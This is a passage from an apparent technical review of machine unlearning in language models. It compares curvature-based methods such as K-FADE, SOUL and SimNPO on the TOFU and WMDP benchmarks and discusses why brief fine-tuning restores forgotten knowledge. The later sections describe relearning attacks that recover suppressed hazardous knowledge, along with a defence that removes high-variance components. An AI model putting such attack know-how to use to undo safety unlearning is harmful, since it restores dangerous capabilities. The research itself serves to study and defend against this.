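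On a small language model that had to forget 10% of TOFU, K-FAC did much better than the diagonal approximation, which eventually reached a high forget quality too but did far more damage to the rest of the model. This is good evidence that interactions between weights matter at this scale, as Golatkar and colleagues found for Newton steps in image classifiers. But the diagonal was tested with damping of only 10⁻¹⁰, so the result may not apply to AIM, which adds the mean score.

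The next table compares K-FADE with other methods on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Forget quality here is the p-value itself, so 1 is best. The last two columns measure overlap with the correct answers.

| Method | Forget quality | General usefulness | Overlap, retained | Overlap, forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| SimNPO, no curvature | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
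| SOUL, diagonal curvature | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

SOUL, the diagonal method, forgot far more than retraining would and answered some questions with strings of unrelated characters. SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO that doesn't use curvature, came closer to the retrained model. K-FADE came closest on forget quality, but its reported result is the best of several runs with different step sizes, selected partly by comparison with the retrained model. SOUL and SimNPO were run only with their published settings.

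On WMDP, K-FADE suppressed hazardous answers about as well as RMU, which disrupts the model's internal responses to forgotten text. K-FADE changed the answers to ordinary instructions less, with an average divergence of 0.029 compared with 0.053 for RMU. For the biology questions, K-FADE needed only 4,000 Wikipedia passages as retained data.

The owner can try new values for the damping and the step size with little extra computation, because these can be changed after computing the matrix and the gradients. Computing the most accurate version of the matrix took about as long as repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set. Using K-FAC or a smaller sample was faster.

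*FIRM* (2026) reports a narrower advantage for Fisher information in models that several organisations train together without pooling their data. On TOFU, overlap with the forgotten answers was 70.00% for FIRM and 71.85% for a rival method called FULM, while overlap with the retained answers was about 95.5% for both. FIRM needed a scaling factor of 16 to reach these results and FULM a factor of 1, so a setting that works for one method is a poor guide to the other. Both figures for forgotten answers are far above the 41% of the retrained Llama model in the table, although the models differ.

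### What remains of the tangent kernel

Tangent-kernel scrubbing in its original form would be impossible at this scale. A language model has an output for each word fragment in its vocabulary at each position in the text, so with 3,600 retained answers of 50 fragments each and a vocabulary of 32,000, the kernel would have almost 6 billion rows.

Researchers still use the linear approximation to explain how unlearned models behave. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ask why a little fine-tuning brings forgotten knowledge back. They split a model's internal responses into principal components, ordered by how much the responses vary along each one, and found that unlearning mostly changes the components with the largest variance. Their linear analysis predicts that after T steps of further training, the share of the change that has been reversed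 along a component with variance σ² is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. If cσ² is 0.1 for one component and 0.001 for another, 20 steps reverse 86% of the change in the first and 2% in the second.

To reach this result, they assume the kernel is roughly the same for every pair of texts. That rules out selective forgetting, because a step on a forgotten text would change the response to every retained text by the same amount. The analysis can therefore be used to find which components recover quickly, but not how to forget one text and keep another.

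As a remedy, it suggests removing the high-variance components from the responses before computing the unlearning loss. With this change, the most robust existing method tested scored 31.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after an attacker's fine-tuning, down from 37.2%. Removing the same number of random components instead gave 37.6%, which supports the choice of components. The change requires computing the principal components but not a kernel.

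Xiao and colleagues warn that the linear approximation is useful only while the step size and number of steps are modest. They argue that unlearning normally meets this condition because larger changes would ruin the model. But in their own cybersecurity test, RMU lowered MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 52.8%, so some of the runs they want to explain may not meet it.
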